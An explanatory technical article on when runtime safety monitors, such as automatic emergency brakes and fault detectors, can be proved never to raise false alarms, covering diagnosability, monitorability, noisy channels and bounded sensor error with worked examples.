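# When can a safety monitor be proved never to raise a false alarm?

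## What is a false alarm, and what would a proof of its absence say?

A safety monitor is a component that observes a running system and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when a stated condition holds. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake scans the road ahead with cameras or radar and applies the brakes without waiting for the driver when its computer predicts an imminent collision. A false alarm occurs when the monitor acts although its condition does not hold, as when the car brakes hard on an empty road. Engineers can test a monitor and count its false alarms. For some monitors, they can also prove from stated assumptions that false alarms will never happen.

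False alarms can do enough harm to make a proof of their absence worth having. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating heavy trucks that braked with no apparent obstruction ahead, and its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports that may relate to the defect, 24 of them involving a crash. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević explain in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* that such a crash can happen when the driver behind does not expect sudden braking in ordinary traffic and runs into the car. In the self-driving designs they study, a simple checker can reject the main driving computer's plans, and they note that the system is frequently unavailable if the checker often rejects good ones.

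People may also stop trusting the alarm, though there is less evidence for this. When NHTSA wrote its rule on emergency brakes (Federal Register, 2024), carmakers and dealers asked for a switch to turn the brake off. The dealers' association told the agency that false positives were a significant source of complaints, and that only 59 percent of respondents to a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their systems. But the association wanted the switch, and drivers can be dissatisfied for other reasons. NHTSA accepted that the complaints exist but refused the switch, because a brake can't prevent collisions while it is turned off.

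### The two errors

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. Engineers also call a false alarm a false positive, and a missed alarm a false negative.

| | The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The condition holds** | correct alarm | missed alarm |
| **The condition does not hold** | false alarm | correct silence |

A "false-alarm rate" can mean several things, depending on the denominator. Suppose an automatic brake makes a million decisions, and a collision is imminent in ten of them. It reacts in nine of those ten cases and in 90 harmless ones. False alarms then occur in about 0.009 percent of harmless cases but make up about 91 percent of all alarms, and the driver will notice the second figure. If a monitor raises some alarms and none of them is false, both figures are zero.

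### False by which standard?

When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, there is smoke but no fire. Whether the alarm is false depends on the reference standard, which is what we judge the alarm against. At least four such standards are in use for monitors, and the same event can count as a false alarm under one but not another.

A car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a flat steel plate that a road crew has laid over a trench. Its emergency brake adds 0.3 g of deceleration (g is the acceleration due to gravity), although there is nothing to hit.

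One can judge this by a written rule. The US rule for light vehicles, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains this test. Automatic braking over the plate must add less than 0.25 g to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. A car that adds 0.3 g fails and one that adds 0.2 g passes, although the plate is equally dangerous in both cases. Consumer Reports objected that passengers notice braking of 0.25 g, and asked for a limit of zero. The rule has one other false-activation test, a drive between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place on a dry track with no rain, fog or overhead structures, so a needless stop under a bridge in the rain does not breach this part of the rule. NHTSA adds that it may still treat excessive false activations as a safety defect. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation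 Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, the agency wants to move the rule's start date for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031.

Most people would rather judge an alarm by actual danger, meaning whether the car would have hit something if it had not braked. By this standard, the braking at the plate is a false alarm at both 0.3 g and 0.2 g. This standard is the natural one, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on something that did not happen. Once a car has stopped short of a pedestrian, nobody can be certain that it would otherwise have hit them. The monitor cannot be certain either. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception system has no access at run time to the ground truth, that is, to whether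 an object is really there. It can only look for errors indirectly, for example by comparing one sensor with another. A proof can still use actual danger as its standard, because it is about a model of the world in which the true position of every object is a variable. Whether the model matches the real road is a separate question.

A risk threshold is a less demanding standard, under which an alarm is correct if the probability of a collision, given the available information, exceeded a chosen limit. Say that radar echoes like the one from the plate come from a stopped car in 2 percent of cases, and that the designer has set the brake to act at 1 percent. Then braking was correct, even though the road was clear. Mehmed and colleagues use this kind of standard when they define "free space" as the area in which the vehicle can manoeuvre with a sufficiently high probability of no collision.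 A planned path that leaves free space might still be harmless. The probability depends on the information and the model used to compute it. If a camera is added and clearly shows flat steel, the 2 percent drops to almost nothing, and the same braking becomes a false alarm. A claim about false alarms under this standard therefore has to specify the information and the probability model along with the threshold.

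The fourth standard is similarity to training data, and it applies to monitors that watch a neural network. Cheng and colleagues describe monitors that record which of a network's neurons switch on for each image in the training data, then flag any image that produces an unrecorded pattern. An alarm is correct if the image is unlike the training data, whether or not there is any danger. An alarm at the steel plate may well be correct if the data contained no steel plates, but it may become false if photographs of plates are added. Under this standard, the monitor should not raise an alarm for a stopped lorry dead ahead if the data contains many similar lorries. The standard is the vaguest of the four because, as Cheng and colleagues remark, machine learning has no unambiguous definition of what counts as unlike the training data.

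So the braking at the plate is a false alarm by the written rule and by actual danger, correct by the risk threshold, and possibly correct by similarity. Real disputes also involve different standards. NHTSA has received 1,294 complaints of inadvertent braking in two Honda models, and many of the owners say either that dealers could not reproduce the fault or that they were told it was normal operation. An owner who judges the braking by the empty road and a dealer who judges it by the system's intended behavior can both be right. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a paper on software agents that share data, similarly separates the question of whether an agent broke a rule about reading and writing from whether the breach affected operations.

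### A measured rate, a bound and a guarantee

Claims that a monitor "does not raise false alarms" come in three strengths.

The weakest claim is a measured rate, found by running the monitor on a set of cases and counting the false alarms. NHTSA calls its own two tests "by no means comprehensive", and the industry group ASC objected that a manufacturer could program a vehicle to pass any specific test of this kind. Even a monitor that raises no false alarms on randomly chosen cases may raise them later. If a monitor has a false-alarm probability p per run, the chance of n independent runs without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below roughly 3/n. A thousand runs without a false alarm are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and this bound applies to future cases only if they resemble the tested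 ones.

A false-alarm bound is a proof that the probability of a false alarm is at most some chosen number above zero. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give a clean example. Their monitor watches a system that comes with a certificate, a function of the system's state that is supposed to fall on average from step to step. While it does, it proves something useful, such as that a robot will reach its target. The monitor's job is to notice if the certificate has stopped being valid in the real environment. Write Vₙ = 1 if the monitor has raised an alarm by its n-th observation. They construct the monitor so that, whenever the certificate is in fact valid,

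$$\mathbb{P}(\exists n : V_n = 1) \le \delta$$

where the user chooses δ, say 0.01. The "there exists n" matters a great deal. It bounds the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the run. A bound of one in a thousand on each separate decision would be much weaker: a monitor that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes, and if its errors are independent it will almost certainly have raised a false alarm by then.

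Bounds and measurements often appear together, which is one reason readers confuse them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proves a bound α for a similar problem, then reports simulations with certificates known to be valid, so every alarm was false. The highest alarm rates were 11.40 percent for one monitor and 3.50 percent for another, and the paper describes its results as consistent with the proof. A rate below α is reassuring, and a rate far above it would have exposed a mistake, but only the theorem covers runs that were not simulated.

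The strongest claim is a no-false-alarm guarantee: for every behaviour allowed by the assumptions, an alarm implies the condition. If A is the set of behaviours σ that the assumptions allow,

$$\forall \sigma \in A,\ \forall n:\quad \text{alarm}(\sigma, n) \Rightarrow \text{condition}(\sigma, n)$$

No probability or count of test cases appears here. Giacobbe and colleagues also give a small example. Some of their certificates must keep their value within an interval [l, u] whenever the system is in a certain region. A monitor for that requirement raises an alarm only when it observes a value outside the interval while the system is in the region. Every alarm is therefore an observed violation, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 0. For the requirement on the value's average fall from step to step, they accept a false-alarm rate of δ, because an average can't be observed in a single step.

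Everything in the formula has to be written down before anyone can prove it, and this alone excludes many systems. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that conventional software can reach very high reliability partly because it has a specification, which learned components generally lack. The assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the condition. Mehmed and colleagues state theirs in the model as a variable that is true only while, for example, the main computer and the monitor have not both failed. Their theorem is an implication with that variable as its premise, so it places no limit on what the vehicle does if both fail.

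### The silent monitor

There is an easy way to satisfy the guarantee, which is to build a monitor that never raises an alarm. The left-hand side of the implication is then always false, so the implication is always true. A car with its emergency brake disconnected will never brake for a steel plate. The silent monitor also meets every false-alarm bound, since its probability of a false alarm is zero. (Bad assumptions achieve the same for any monitor. If they contradict each other, no behaviour satisfies them, and the guarantee holds for an empty set of cases.)

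A useful result must therefore also establish what the monitor still detects. Ideally, it would prove the converse, that the monitor raises an alarm soon enough to matter whenever the condition holds. A monitor that never stops raising alarms satisfies the converse just as easily, so the two requirements are demanding only together. The US braking rule includes both. The disconnected brake would pass the two false-activation tests but fail the requirement that the car stop short of a stationary vehicle, with no help from the driver, at test speeds from 10 to 80 km/h.

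Some papers prove results about both false and missed alarms, while others cover only false alarms. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reports a machine-checked proof that covers both. It explains that this was possible because its monitor looks for patterns in a completed history of operations, and the history alone determines whether a pattern is present. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms but test detection by experiment, and they call the accuracy of their monitor an "empirical claim". Mehmed and colleagues leave missed alarms to diverse design and certification. A theorem about false alarms alone is legitimate, but it does not show that the monitor works.

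The usual technical word for such theorems, "sound", makes that misreading easier. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a "sound one-sided alarm" raises only genuine alarms. People who analyse program code for bugs tend to mean the reverse, that the analysis misses no bug of the kind it looks for. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns networks of small connected devices, uses "soundness" for both ideas. Lost messages cannot produce a false report of a violation, and when the monitor detects that messages are missing, it reports "unknown" instead of giving the all-clear. The phrases "no false alarms" and "no missed alarms" are longer but unambiguous.

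## When can a monitor know enough never to be wrong?

A machine produces one of two events, a or b, at each step. While healthy, it alternates between a and b, starting with a. A fault may occur at any step, or never, and from that step on the machine produces only a. The monitor receives each event as it occurs but cannot observe the fault itself. The sequence of events it has received so far is its trace. A run is the complete behaviour of the machine, including any fault.

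An alarm counts as correct here if the fault has already occurred, and as false otherwise. We assume that the machine behaves as described and that the sensor reports every letter correctly.

After the trace a, b, a, the machine may be healthy, or it may have broken at the third step, where a healthy machine would also have produced a. A monitor computes its output from the trace, so it must give the same output for both runs. An alarm would be false in the healthy run, while silence would miss the fault in the other, at least for now. The monitor can distinguish the two runs one step later, because a healthy machine then produces b and a broken one produces a.

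The same reasoning applies to any system. If a healthy run and a faulty run produce the same trace, every monitor either raises a false alarm on the healthy run or stays silent on the faulty one. A faster computer or a better algorithm makes no difference, because the trace doesn't contain the information needed to tell the runs apart. Letting the monitor toss a coin doesn't help either, because it would raise an alarm with the same probability in both runs.

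### The best monitor without false alarms

This principle gives the best possible monitor. Given a trace, the monitor lists every run that the assumptions allow and that would have produced the trace. It raises an alarm exactly when every run on the list contains a fault. The actual run is always on the list, so whenever the alarm sounds, the actual run contains a fault.

No other monitor without false alarms can detect more than this rule does. When the rule stays silent on a trace, the list for that trace contains a healthy run. If another monitor raised an alarm there, that alarm would be false if the healthy run were the actual one. In *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, a paper on fault detectors for spacecraft and similar systems, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) call a monitor "maximal" if it raises its alarm as early and as often as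 the observations permit.

The monitor only needs to store the states the machine could currently be in, each marked with whether a fault occurred on the way there, rather than whole runs. After a, b, a, the list has two entries, "healthy, about to produce b" and "faulty". If the next letter is a, the monitor removes the healthy entry and raises the alarm. For this machine, the rule amounts to raising an alarm after two a's in a row.

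Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, warns that a monitor built in advance can be exponentially larger than the model of the system, because it needs a separate state for each list that could arise. A monitor can instead update a single list as it runs, which saves memory but takes time at every step. That matters on a satellite, where, as Bozzano and colleagues point out, the fault detector runs on board with limited time and computing power.

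The construction works whether or not the faults are detectable. If some healthy run always remains on the list, the monitor stays silent. In many systems, a fault can be detected only some of the time. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. They therefore require that every alarm be correct, and that the monitor stay silent only if the fault did not occur or the available observations could not have revealed it. The second requirement is weaker than "no missed alarms", so a monitor can meet it even when some faults leave no visible sign.

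### Detecting every fault in time

To detect every fault as well, the system has to satisfy an extra condition called diagnosability, which Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, writes it as a formula. Let e be true at the step where a fault occurs, and let D be the longest acceptable delay, counted in steps. The system is diagnosable with delay D if

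$$\mathsf{G}\,(e \rightarrow \mathsf{X}^D\, \mathsf{K}\, \mathsf{P}\, e)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- G: at every step of every run.
- Xᴰ: D steps later.
- P e: a fault has occurred at this step or an earlier one.
- K φ: the statement φ is true in every allowed run that has produced the same trace so far.

K stands for "knows", but it describes only a set of runs. The formula requires that, D steps after any fault, every run compatible with the trace the monitor has received contains a fault.

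Bollig proves that the formula holds exactly when some monitor both raises an alarm in every run where a fault occurred at least D steps ago and stays silent in every run that has been free of faults so far.

Suppose first that the formula holds, and consider the best monitor described above. As already shown, it raises no false alarms, whether or not the formula holds. Now suppose a fault occurs at step k. By the formula, every run compatible with the trace at step k + D contains a fault, so the alarm sounds. It stays on because further observations can remove runs from the list but never put one back.

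For the other direction, suppose that a monitor has both properties but the formula fails. Then there is a run w with a fault at some step k, and a second run w′ that has the same trace up to step k + D but no fault. The monitor detects faults within D steps, so it raises an alarm on w by step k + D. Since the two traces are identical up to that step, it also raises an alarm on w′. This contradicts the assumption that the monitor has no false alarms.

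For the a, b machine, D = 1 is enough. If the fault occurs when a healthy machine would produce b, the wrong letter appears immediately after an a. If it occurs when a healthy machine would produce a, the second a in a row comes one step later. A delay of 0 is too short, as the trace a, b, a showed.

Checking whether a system is diagnosable often takes much less computation than building the monitor. Cassez describes a method that runs two copies of the model side by side. The first copy may develop a fault, the second never does, and both must produce the same observations. If the pair can continue forever after the first copy's fault, the system is not diagnosable; otherwise it is. The time this takes grows with the square of the model's size. If a diagnosable system's model has |Q| states, a monitor can detect every fault within 2|Q|² steps. The a, b machine has three states, so its limit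 is 18 steps, far more than necessary.

Whether this limit exists depends on the kind of model. Bollig gives an example in which a faulty system must eventually produce a signal that reveals the fault, but may take any finite number of steps first. A monitor then detects every fault eventually, but no deadline D holds for all of them, so the monitor is of little use for a brake or a reactor.

Diagnosability also lets a monitor give an all-clear. Bollig shows that the formula is equivalent to a second one about healthy runs. If no fault has occurred, every run compatible with the trace was still healthy D steps ago. The monitor can therefore confirm the system's past health with the same delay it needs to detect faults.

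The discussion so far concerns faults that have already happened, but an emergency brake must predict a collision and act before it. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) describes a separate condition, predictability, as necessary and sufficient for predicting every fault with neither false nor missed alarms. The a, b machine does not meet this condition. Before the fault occurs, every trace is compatible with a run in which the fault never occurs, so any early warning could turn out to be false.

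### When the sensor can't tell a from b

Suppose the sensor instead reports x for both letters. Zhao and colleagues represent such a sensor as an observation mask, a function that assigns each event a symbol, or no symbol if the event is invisible. Two events with the same symbol are indistinguishable.

The machine and its fault are the same as before, but with this sensor every run produces the trace x, x, x and so on. If a monitor raises an alarm after n of these symbols, it will also do so in a healthy run, where the alarm is false. Since this holds for every n, the only monitor without false alarms is one that never raises an alarm, and it can't detect the fault.

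In computer security, a system is called opaque if an observer can never infer that a secret event has occurred. Bollig writes this as G ¬K P s, where s is the secret and ¬ means "not". If the secret is a fault, a monitor for an opaque system can be sure of avoiding false alarms only by never raising an alarm. Monitor designers therefore want to avoid opacity, although it is useful for keeping secrets.

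Bollig shows that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and all known methods can take exponential time. Checking whether a monitor can ever detect any fault is this hard, even though checking whether it detects every fault within D steps takes only polynomial time. Detecting every fault is easier to check because a single pair of runs with the same trace, one faulty and one healthy, disproves diagnosability. Showing that an alarm is possible requires finding a trace that no healthy run could have produced, which means tracking all the healthy runs together.

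Extra information, such as the time from a clock, can make up for a poor sensor. Cassez discusses a system that produces *a* and later *b*. Without a fault, *b* follows within 3 time units. If a faulty system always takes longer than 3, a monitor with a clock can recognise the fault from the delay alone. But if the fault can occur after 2 time units and *b* can follow immediately, a delay of 2.7 time units is possible with or without the fault, so the system is not diagnosable. Checking diagnosability for such timed systems is PSPACE-complete.

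Another option is to add a second monitor with a different view. If neither monitor raises false alarms, a system that sounds the alarm whenever either one does won't raise any either. Bollig gives an example where a fault is followed by one of two signals, and each monitor sees a different one. Either monitor alone would miss some faults, but together they detect every fault one step after it occurs.

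### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Whether a fault has already happened is settled, but many requirements, such as "the pump eventually starts", are about the whole run, including the part still to come. A monitor may be unable to decide whether such a requirement holds while the system is still running.

Bollig uses three verdicts. The monitor reports "true" if every run compatible with the trace satisfies the requirement, "false" if every such run violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. The first two verdicts are permanent, since further observations can only rule out compatible runs. If only "false" counts as an alarm, these definitions guarantee that every alarm is correct, but the monitor may report "not yet known" forever.

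Suppose the monitor can observe everything but has no information about how the pump behaves, so that any sequence of events is possible. If the pump has not started after a million steps, it may still start at the next one, so no finite trace can show that "the pump eventually starts" is false. If the requirement is instead that the pump run at every step, a single stop shows that it has been violated, but no finite trace can show that it holds, because the pump may stop later.

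| Requirement | Can the monitor report "false"? | Can it report "true"? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump runs at every step | yes | no | yes |
| The pump runs at some step | no | yes | yes |
| The pump runs at the second step | yes | yes | yes |
| The tank fills up, and the pump runs until it does | yes | yes | yes |
| The pump runs infinitely often | no | no | no |
| From some step on, the pump always runs | no | no | no |
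| The pump runs at the second step or infinitely often | no | yes | no |

The last column follows Bollig, who defines a requirement as monitorable if, after every possible trace, some continuation leads to a final verdict. The last requirement in the table is not monitorable. If the pump is off at the second step, only the "infinitely often" part remains, and no later observation can settle it.

A monitor for a monitorable property may never reach a verdict. For example, "the pump runs at some step" is monitorable because the pump could always start, and the monitor would then report "true". If the pump never starts, the monitor never reports anything. Safety engineers usually care more about whether the monitor can report "false".

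Adding a deadline lets the monitor report a violation with certainty. For example, "the pump starts within 100 steps" is false once 100 steps have passed without a start. But the deadline also changes the standard for judging alarms. If the pump starts at step 101, the alarm is correct under the new requirement but would have been false under the old one.

### Assumptions that permit earlier verdicts

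Information about the system can also let a monitor reach a verdict it could never reach otherwise. Suppose the pump can never run after its circuit breaker trips. If the monitor sees the breaker trip before the pump has started, it can report at once that "the pump eventually starts" is false.

In Bollig's example, the monitor can see which mode the system is in but cannot see errors. The system waits for a while and then enters either recovery mode or safe mode. It enters recovery mode only if an error has occurred, and once it is in safe mode, no error will ever occur. A monitor with this model of the system knows that "an error eventually occurs" is false as soon as the system enters safe mode, whereas a monitor without the model could never rule out a future error.

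Adding an assumption removes runs from the list of those compatible with a trace. If every run on the original list was faulty, every run on the shorter list is too. An added assumption can therefore make a verdict come earlier but not later, provided that the actual run satisfies the assumption.

If that proviso fails, the alarm can be false even though the proof contains no mistake, as when an electrician resets the breaker and the pump starts after all. Stronger assumptions allow an earlier alarm, but they can fail in more ways.

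Sometimes the monitor can detect that this has happened. The a, b machine cannot produce a, a, b, because two a's in a row mean that it is broken and a broken machine never produces b. The list of runs compatible with this trace is therefore empty, so "every run on the list is faulty" and "every run on the list is healthy" are both trivially true. Bollig avoids the problem by defining verdicts only for traces that the model can produce. A monitor in use may still observe a trace that the model cannot produce, and it should report this as a failure of its assumptions, separately from its ordinary alarms.

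### Systems that behave at random

Now suppose the machine chooses its letters at random and, for simplicity, is either healthy or faulty from the start. At each step, a healthy machine produces the letter a with probability 1/2, and a faulty one with probability 9/10. Either kind of machine can produce any finite sequence of letters, even a thousand a's in a row. The list of compatible runs therefore always includes a healthy one, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm is certain to avoid false alarms.

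Still, a long trace is strong evidence. In the long run about half the letters from a healthy machine will be a's, against 90 percent from a faulty one. Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study when such evidence is sufficient. A hidden Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random and shows the observer only a symbol for each state. Take one chain for faulty behaviour and one for healthy behaviour. They are distinguishable if, for every ε > 0, there is a monitor such that

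$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{faulty}}(\text{alarm}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\text{healthy}}(\text{alarm}) \le \varepsilon$$

The second inequality is a false-alarm bound, and ε can be as small as the designer likes, though not zero.

Two chains can differ and still not be distinguishable from a single run. Suppose that healthy and faulty machines differ only in their first letter, which is *a* with probability 1/2 in one and 9/10 in the other, and behave identically afterwards. Waiting longer adds no evidence, so a monitor that watches a single run can't make its chance of error arbitrarily small. Kiefer and Sistla make this precise with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two chains assign to the same set of infinite observation sequences. The chains are distinguishable exactly when this distance is 1, and in the first-letter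 example it is 0.4.

The same question arises for a single random system whose runs may be correct or faulty. The property is then called monitorability, which differs from the notion in the table above. Kiefer and Sistla show that an algorithm can decide it in polynomial time, correcting an earlier claim that none could. They also construct a monitor that raises an alarm on a faulty chain with probability 1 and on a healthy chain with probability at most ε. The expected number of observations before a correct alarm grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so lowering ε from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand roughly doubles their bound on the wait.

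Strong monitorability demands more, namely that both error probabilities be exactly zero. In a finite chain, every finite trace that a healthy run can produce has a positive probability. A false-alarm probability of zero therefore means that no healthy run ever triggers the alarm, which is the no-false-alarm guarantee again. The random a, b machine is monitorable but not strongly monitorable. Deciding strong monitorability is PSPACE-complete, so the stricter guarantee is harder both to achieve and to check for. (Testing whether a particular automaton, already built, raises false alarms on a given chain is a separate problem.)

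### Lost and corrupted messages

So far every observation has reached the monitor intact. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, drop this assumption. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings, which force engineers to adjust the monitors by hand. Their paper introduces a logic, EDMon, with four basic kinds of disturbance. Each of them is enough to defeat the monitor that raises an alarm at two a's in a row:

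| Disturbance | A healthy machine sends | The monitor might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter (a message arrives twice) | a, b, a, b | a, a, b, a, b |
| Loss | a, b, a, b | a, a, b |
| Reordering (two neighbours swap places) | a, b, a, b | a, a, b, b |
| Corruption (one message turns into another) | a, b, a, b | a, a, a, b |

The monitor raises a false alarm in every row. Its proof is still valid, but the assumption that the sensor reports each letter correctly no longer holds.

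EDMon treats a disturbance μ as a relation between what the system sent and what arrived. It also has an operator D, read "determines". (This D has nothing to do with the delay D above.) The statement D A is true if the messages so far guarantee A, whatever follows. The requirement for an alarm without false alarms then takes a compact form. If A is the condition that the alarm signals, the monitor may raise it on receiving a message sequence t only if

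$$[\mu^-]\, \mathsf{D} A$$

is true at t. The symbol μ⁻ runs the disturbance backwards, and the square brackets mean "for all". In words, every sequence that the channel could have turned into t must already guarantee A. This is the old rule with a longer list, because the monitor now has to consider every healthy run that could have produced the trace with the help of the channel.

Ferguson and colleagues organise the field around two questions. They ask which properties are immune to a given disturbance, and for which properties a monitor remains trustworthy when its messages pass through a disturbed channel. For the a, b machine, the answer depends on how many places in the message sequence can be disturbed. Each basic disturbance in EDMon affects at most one place, and a star, as in loss*, allows the disturbance to repeat any number of times.

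If at most one message can get lost, a healthy machine can cause two a's in a row but never three. A monitor that waits for the third a therefore has no false alarms, and it still detects every fault, now within three steps instead of one. The same rule works for a single stutter or a single swap. A single corrupted message can turn a, b, a into a, a, a, so there the monitor has to wait for a fourth a. (If the observations are numbers and the size of the error has a known limit, other methods apply.)

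If the channel can lose any number of messages, waiting longer doesn't help the monitor. Any sequence of letters it receives could be what remains of a long healthy run a, b, a, b, ... after the channel has dropped the rest. The monitor can therefore avoid false alarms only by never raising an alarm, as with the sensor that couldn't tell a from b.

Unlimited reordering can be less harmful. Suppose messages arrive in complete batches, but in scrambled order within each batch. At the end of a batch, a healthy machine has produced either equal numbers of a's and b's or one extra a. If the monitor has counted at least two more a's than b's by then, the machine is faulty, whatever order the messages arrived in.

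If any number of messages can be lost, a simple remedy is to number them. A healthy machine produces b at every even step, so a single a with an even number proves a fault, no matter how many other messages are lost. The monitor raises no false alarms as long as the numbers and letters that arrive are correct, and it detects the fault as soon as one even-numbered message gets through. It can also detect missing messages from gaps in the numbering.

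## What can be guaranteed when sensor error is bounded?

A radar's reading of the distance to an obstacle is usually a little off. If the error never exceeds ε, a reading of r means that the true distance lies between r − ε and r + ε. The monitor's list of compatible runs then covers a range of distances, some of which may be safe and others dangerous.

### Two alarm rules

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes act instantly and slow it at 8 m/s², and we assume for now that it can't steer around the obstacle. A car with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which is 25 m here. *Perception Simplex* (2022), a paper on avoiding collisions when a self-driving car's obstacle detection fails, uses the same formula with 7.5 m/s² to identify the speeds and distances at which a collision is physically avoidable.

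The alarm applies the brakes. An alarm is false if the true distance is 25 m or more, because the car could still have stopped without it. An alarm is missing if the monitor is silent when the true distance is 25 m or less. At exactly 25 m, the driver can still stop, but only by braking at that instant, so we count an alarm there as false and silence as a missing alarm. The range sensor may be off by up to 2 m.

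The certain-danger rule sounds the alarm when every distance compatible with the reading r is dangerous. The largest compatible distance is r + 2, so the alarm sounds at readings below 23 m, and it is never false. The possible-danger rule sounds the alarm when any compatible distance is dangerous. The smallest is r − 2, so the alarm sounds at readings of 27 m or less, and the rule never misses a dangerous distance.

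| | Certain-danger rule | Possible-danger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a reading of | less than 23 m | 27 m or less |
| True distance at the first alarm | about 21 to 25 m | 25 to 29 m |
| Guarantee | no false alarms | no missed alarms |
| Worst case | impact at about 8 m/s | braking starts 4 m too early |

The impact speed comes from the case where the sensor reads 2 m too far and shows 23 m when the obstacle is only 21 m away. A car that starts braking at that point hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·8·21) = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The late alarm still helps, because braking removes 84 percent of the car's kinetic energy before the impact.

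In general, the certain-danger rule may wait until the distance is 2ε shorter than the stopping distance, and the worst impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\left(\frac{v^2}{2a} - 2\varepsilon\right)} = 2\sqrt{a\varepsilon}$$

The initial speed cancels out, as long as it is at least this high. To keep the worst-case impact speed below 2 m/s, the designer needs a sensor accurate to 12.5 cm. In *Worst Case Analysis of Automotive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Nilsson, Ödblom and Fredriksson derive formulas of this kind for errors along and across the road, and suggest using them to set system requirements.

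With an error of up to 12.5 m, the certain-danger rule may not trigger before the car hits the obstacle at full speed, while the possible-danger rule may brake for an obstacle 50 m away. *Decision Making and Control for Automotive Safety* (Ali, 2012), a thesis on cars that drift or skid off the road, presents both rules as algorithms that allow for errors in the car's measured position and motion and in the estimated shape of the road ahead. *Verification of Collision Avoidance Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Nilsson, Fredriksson and Ödblom, 2014), from the same research group at Chalmers and Volvo, notes that large uncertainty makes the certain-danger algorithm completely passive and the possible-danger algorithm completely active.

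Ali expects carmakers to prefer the rule without false alarms, even though it may miss some necessary interventions, because customers have to accept the system. Once the car is braking, the other rule is better for deciding when to release the brakes. The system can start braking when danger is certain and continue until safety is certain. The same reasoning works for uncertainty that doesn't come from sensors. Ali, Falcone and Sjöberg (2012) apply it to a model of how a driver steers, so that whenever the system detects a threat, the driver is guaranteed to be unable to complete the driving task.

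Many safety metrics for automated vehicles follow the possible-danger rule, with the other driver's behaviour as the unknown. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a metric called MPrISM, which assumes that nearby vehicles will do the worst thing they can. In one scenario, it predicts a collision within 0.6 seconds because it assumes that a neighbouring car will steer into the lane. The paper counts this as a false positive and attributes it to both the worst-case assumption and the metric's crude representation of each vehicle as a circle.

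### When one rule gives both guarantees

If a reading is compatible with both a safe state and a dangerous one, both states lie within ε of the reading, so they are at most 2ε apart. No such reading exists if every safe state is more than 2ε from every dangerous one. The states compatible with any given reading are then either all safe or all dangerous, so the two rules agree, and the monitor never raises a false alarm or misses a dangerous state.

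If sensor error can be as large as ε, and a safe state and a dangerous state are at most 2ε apart, a reading halfway between them could come from either. A monitor that decides from this reading alone must get one of the two cases wrong, for the same reason that no monitor can distinguish a healthy run from a faulty one with the same trace.

The distance to an obstacle shrinks continuously, so there is no natural gap between 25.1 m and 24.9 m. A designer can create one by declaring a zone in which braking counts as neither false nor missed. If an alarm is false only at distances above 29 m, the possible-danger rule gives both guarantees, since it always acts by 25 m and never above 29 m. This changes the reference standard only slightly here, because the car crosses the 4 m zone in 0.2 seconds. With an error of up to 12.5 m, the zone would be 25 m wide and the car would spend 1.25 seconds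 in it, long enough that an attentive driver might well have braked unaided.

Combining several readings can also prevent some false alarms. Say the sensor shows 30 m, so the true distance is between 28 and 32 m. A tenth of a second later the car is 2 m closer, so the distance must be between 26 and 30 m. If the sensor now shows 26 m, that reading alone would allow 24 to 28 m, and the possible-danger rule would trigger braking. Together, the two readings leave only 26 to 28 m, so the car can still stop and the monitor doesn't have to brake yet.

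The worst case does not improve, though. A sensor that always reads 2 m too far gives consistent readings, and the range of distances compatible with them never narrows.

### Fault detection with sets

Control engineers use the same combination of predictions and readings to detect faults. They treat disturbances and measurement errors as "unknown but bounded", meaning that each can take any value within a stated set, and they assume nothing about which values are likely.

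A pump raises the water in a tank by 3 to 4 cm a minute, and a gauge measures the level to within 1 cm. If the gauge shows 50 cm, the level is between 49 and 51 cm. A minute later, the level in a healthy tank must be between 52 and 55 cm, so the gauge must show between 51 and 56 cm. A second reading of 50 cm is impossible for a healthy tank, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the reading is within the range, the monitor keeps the levels that agree with both the prediction and the reading, and repeats the calculation.

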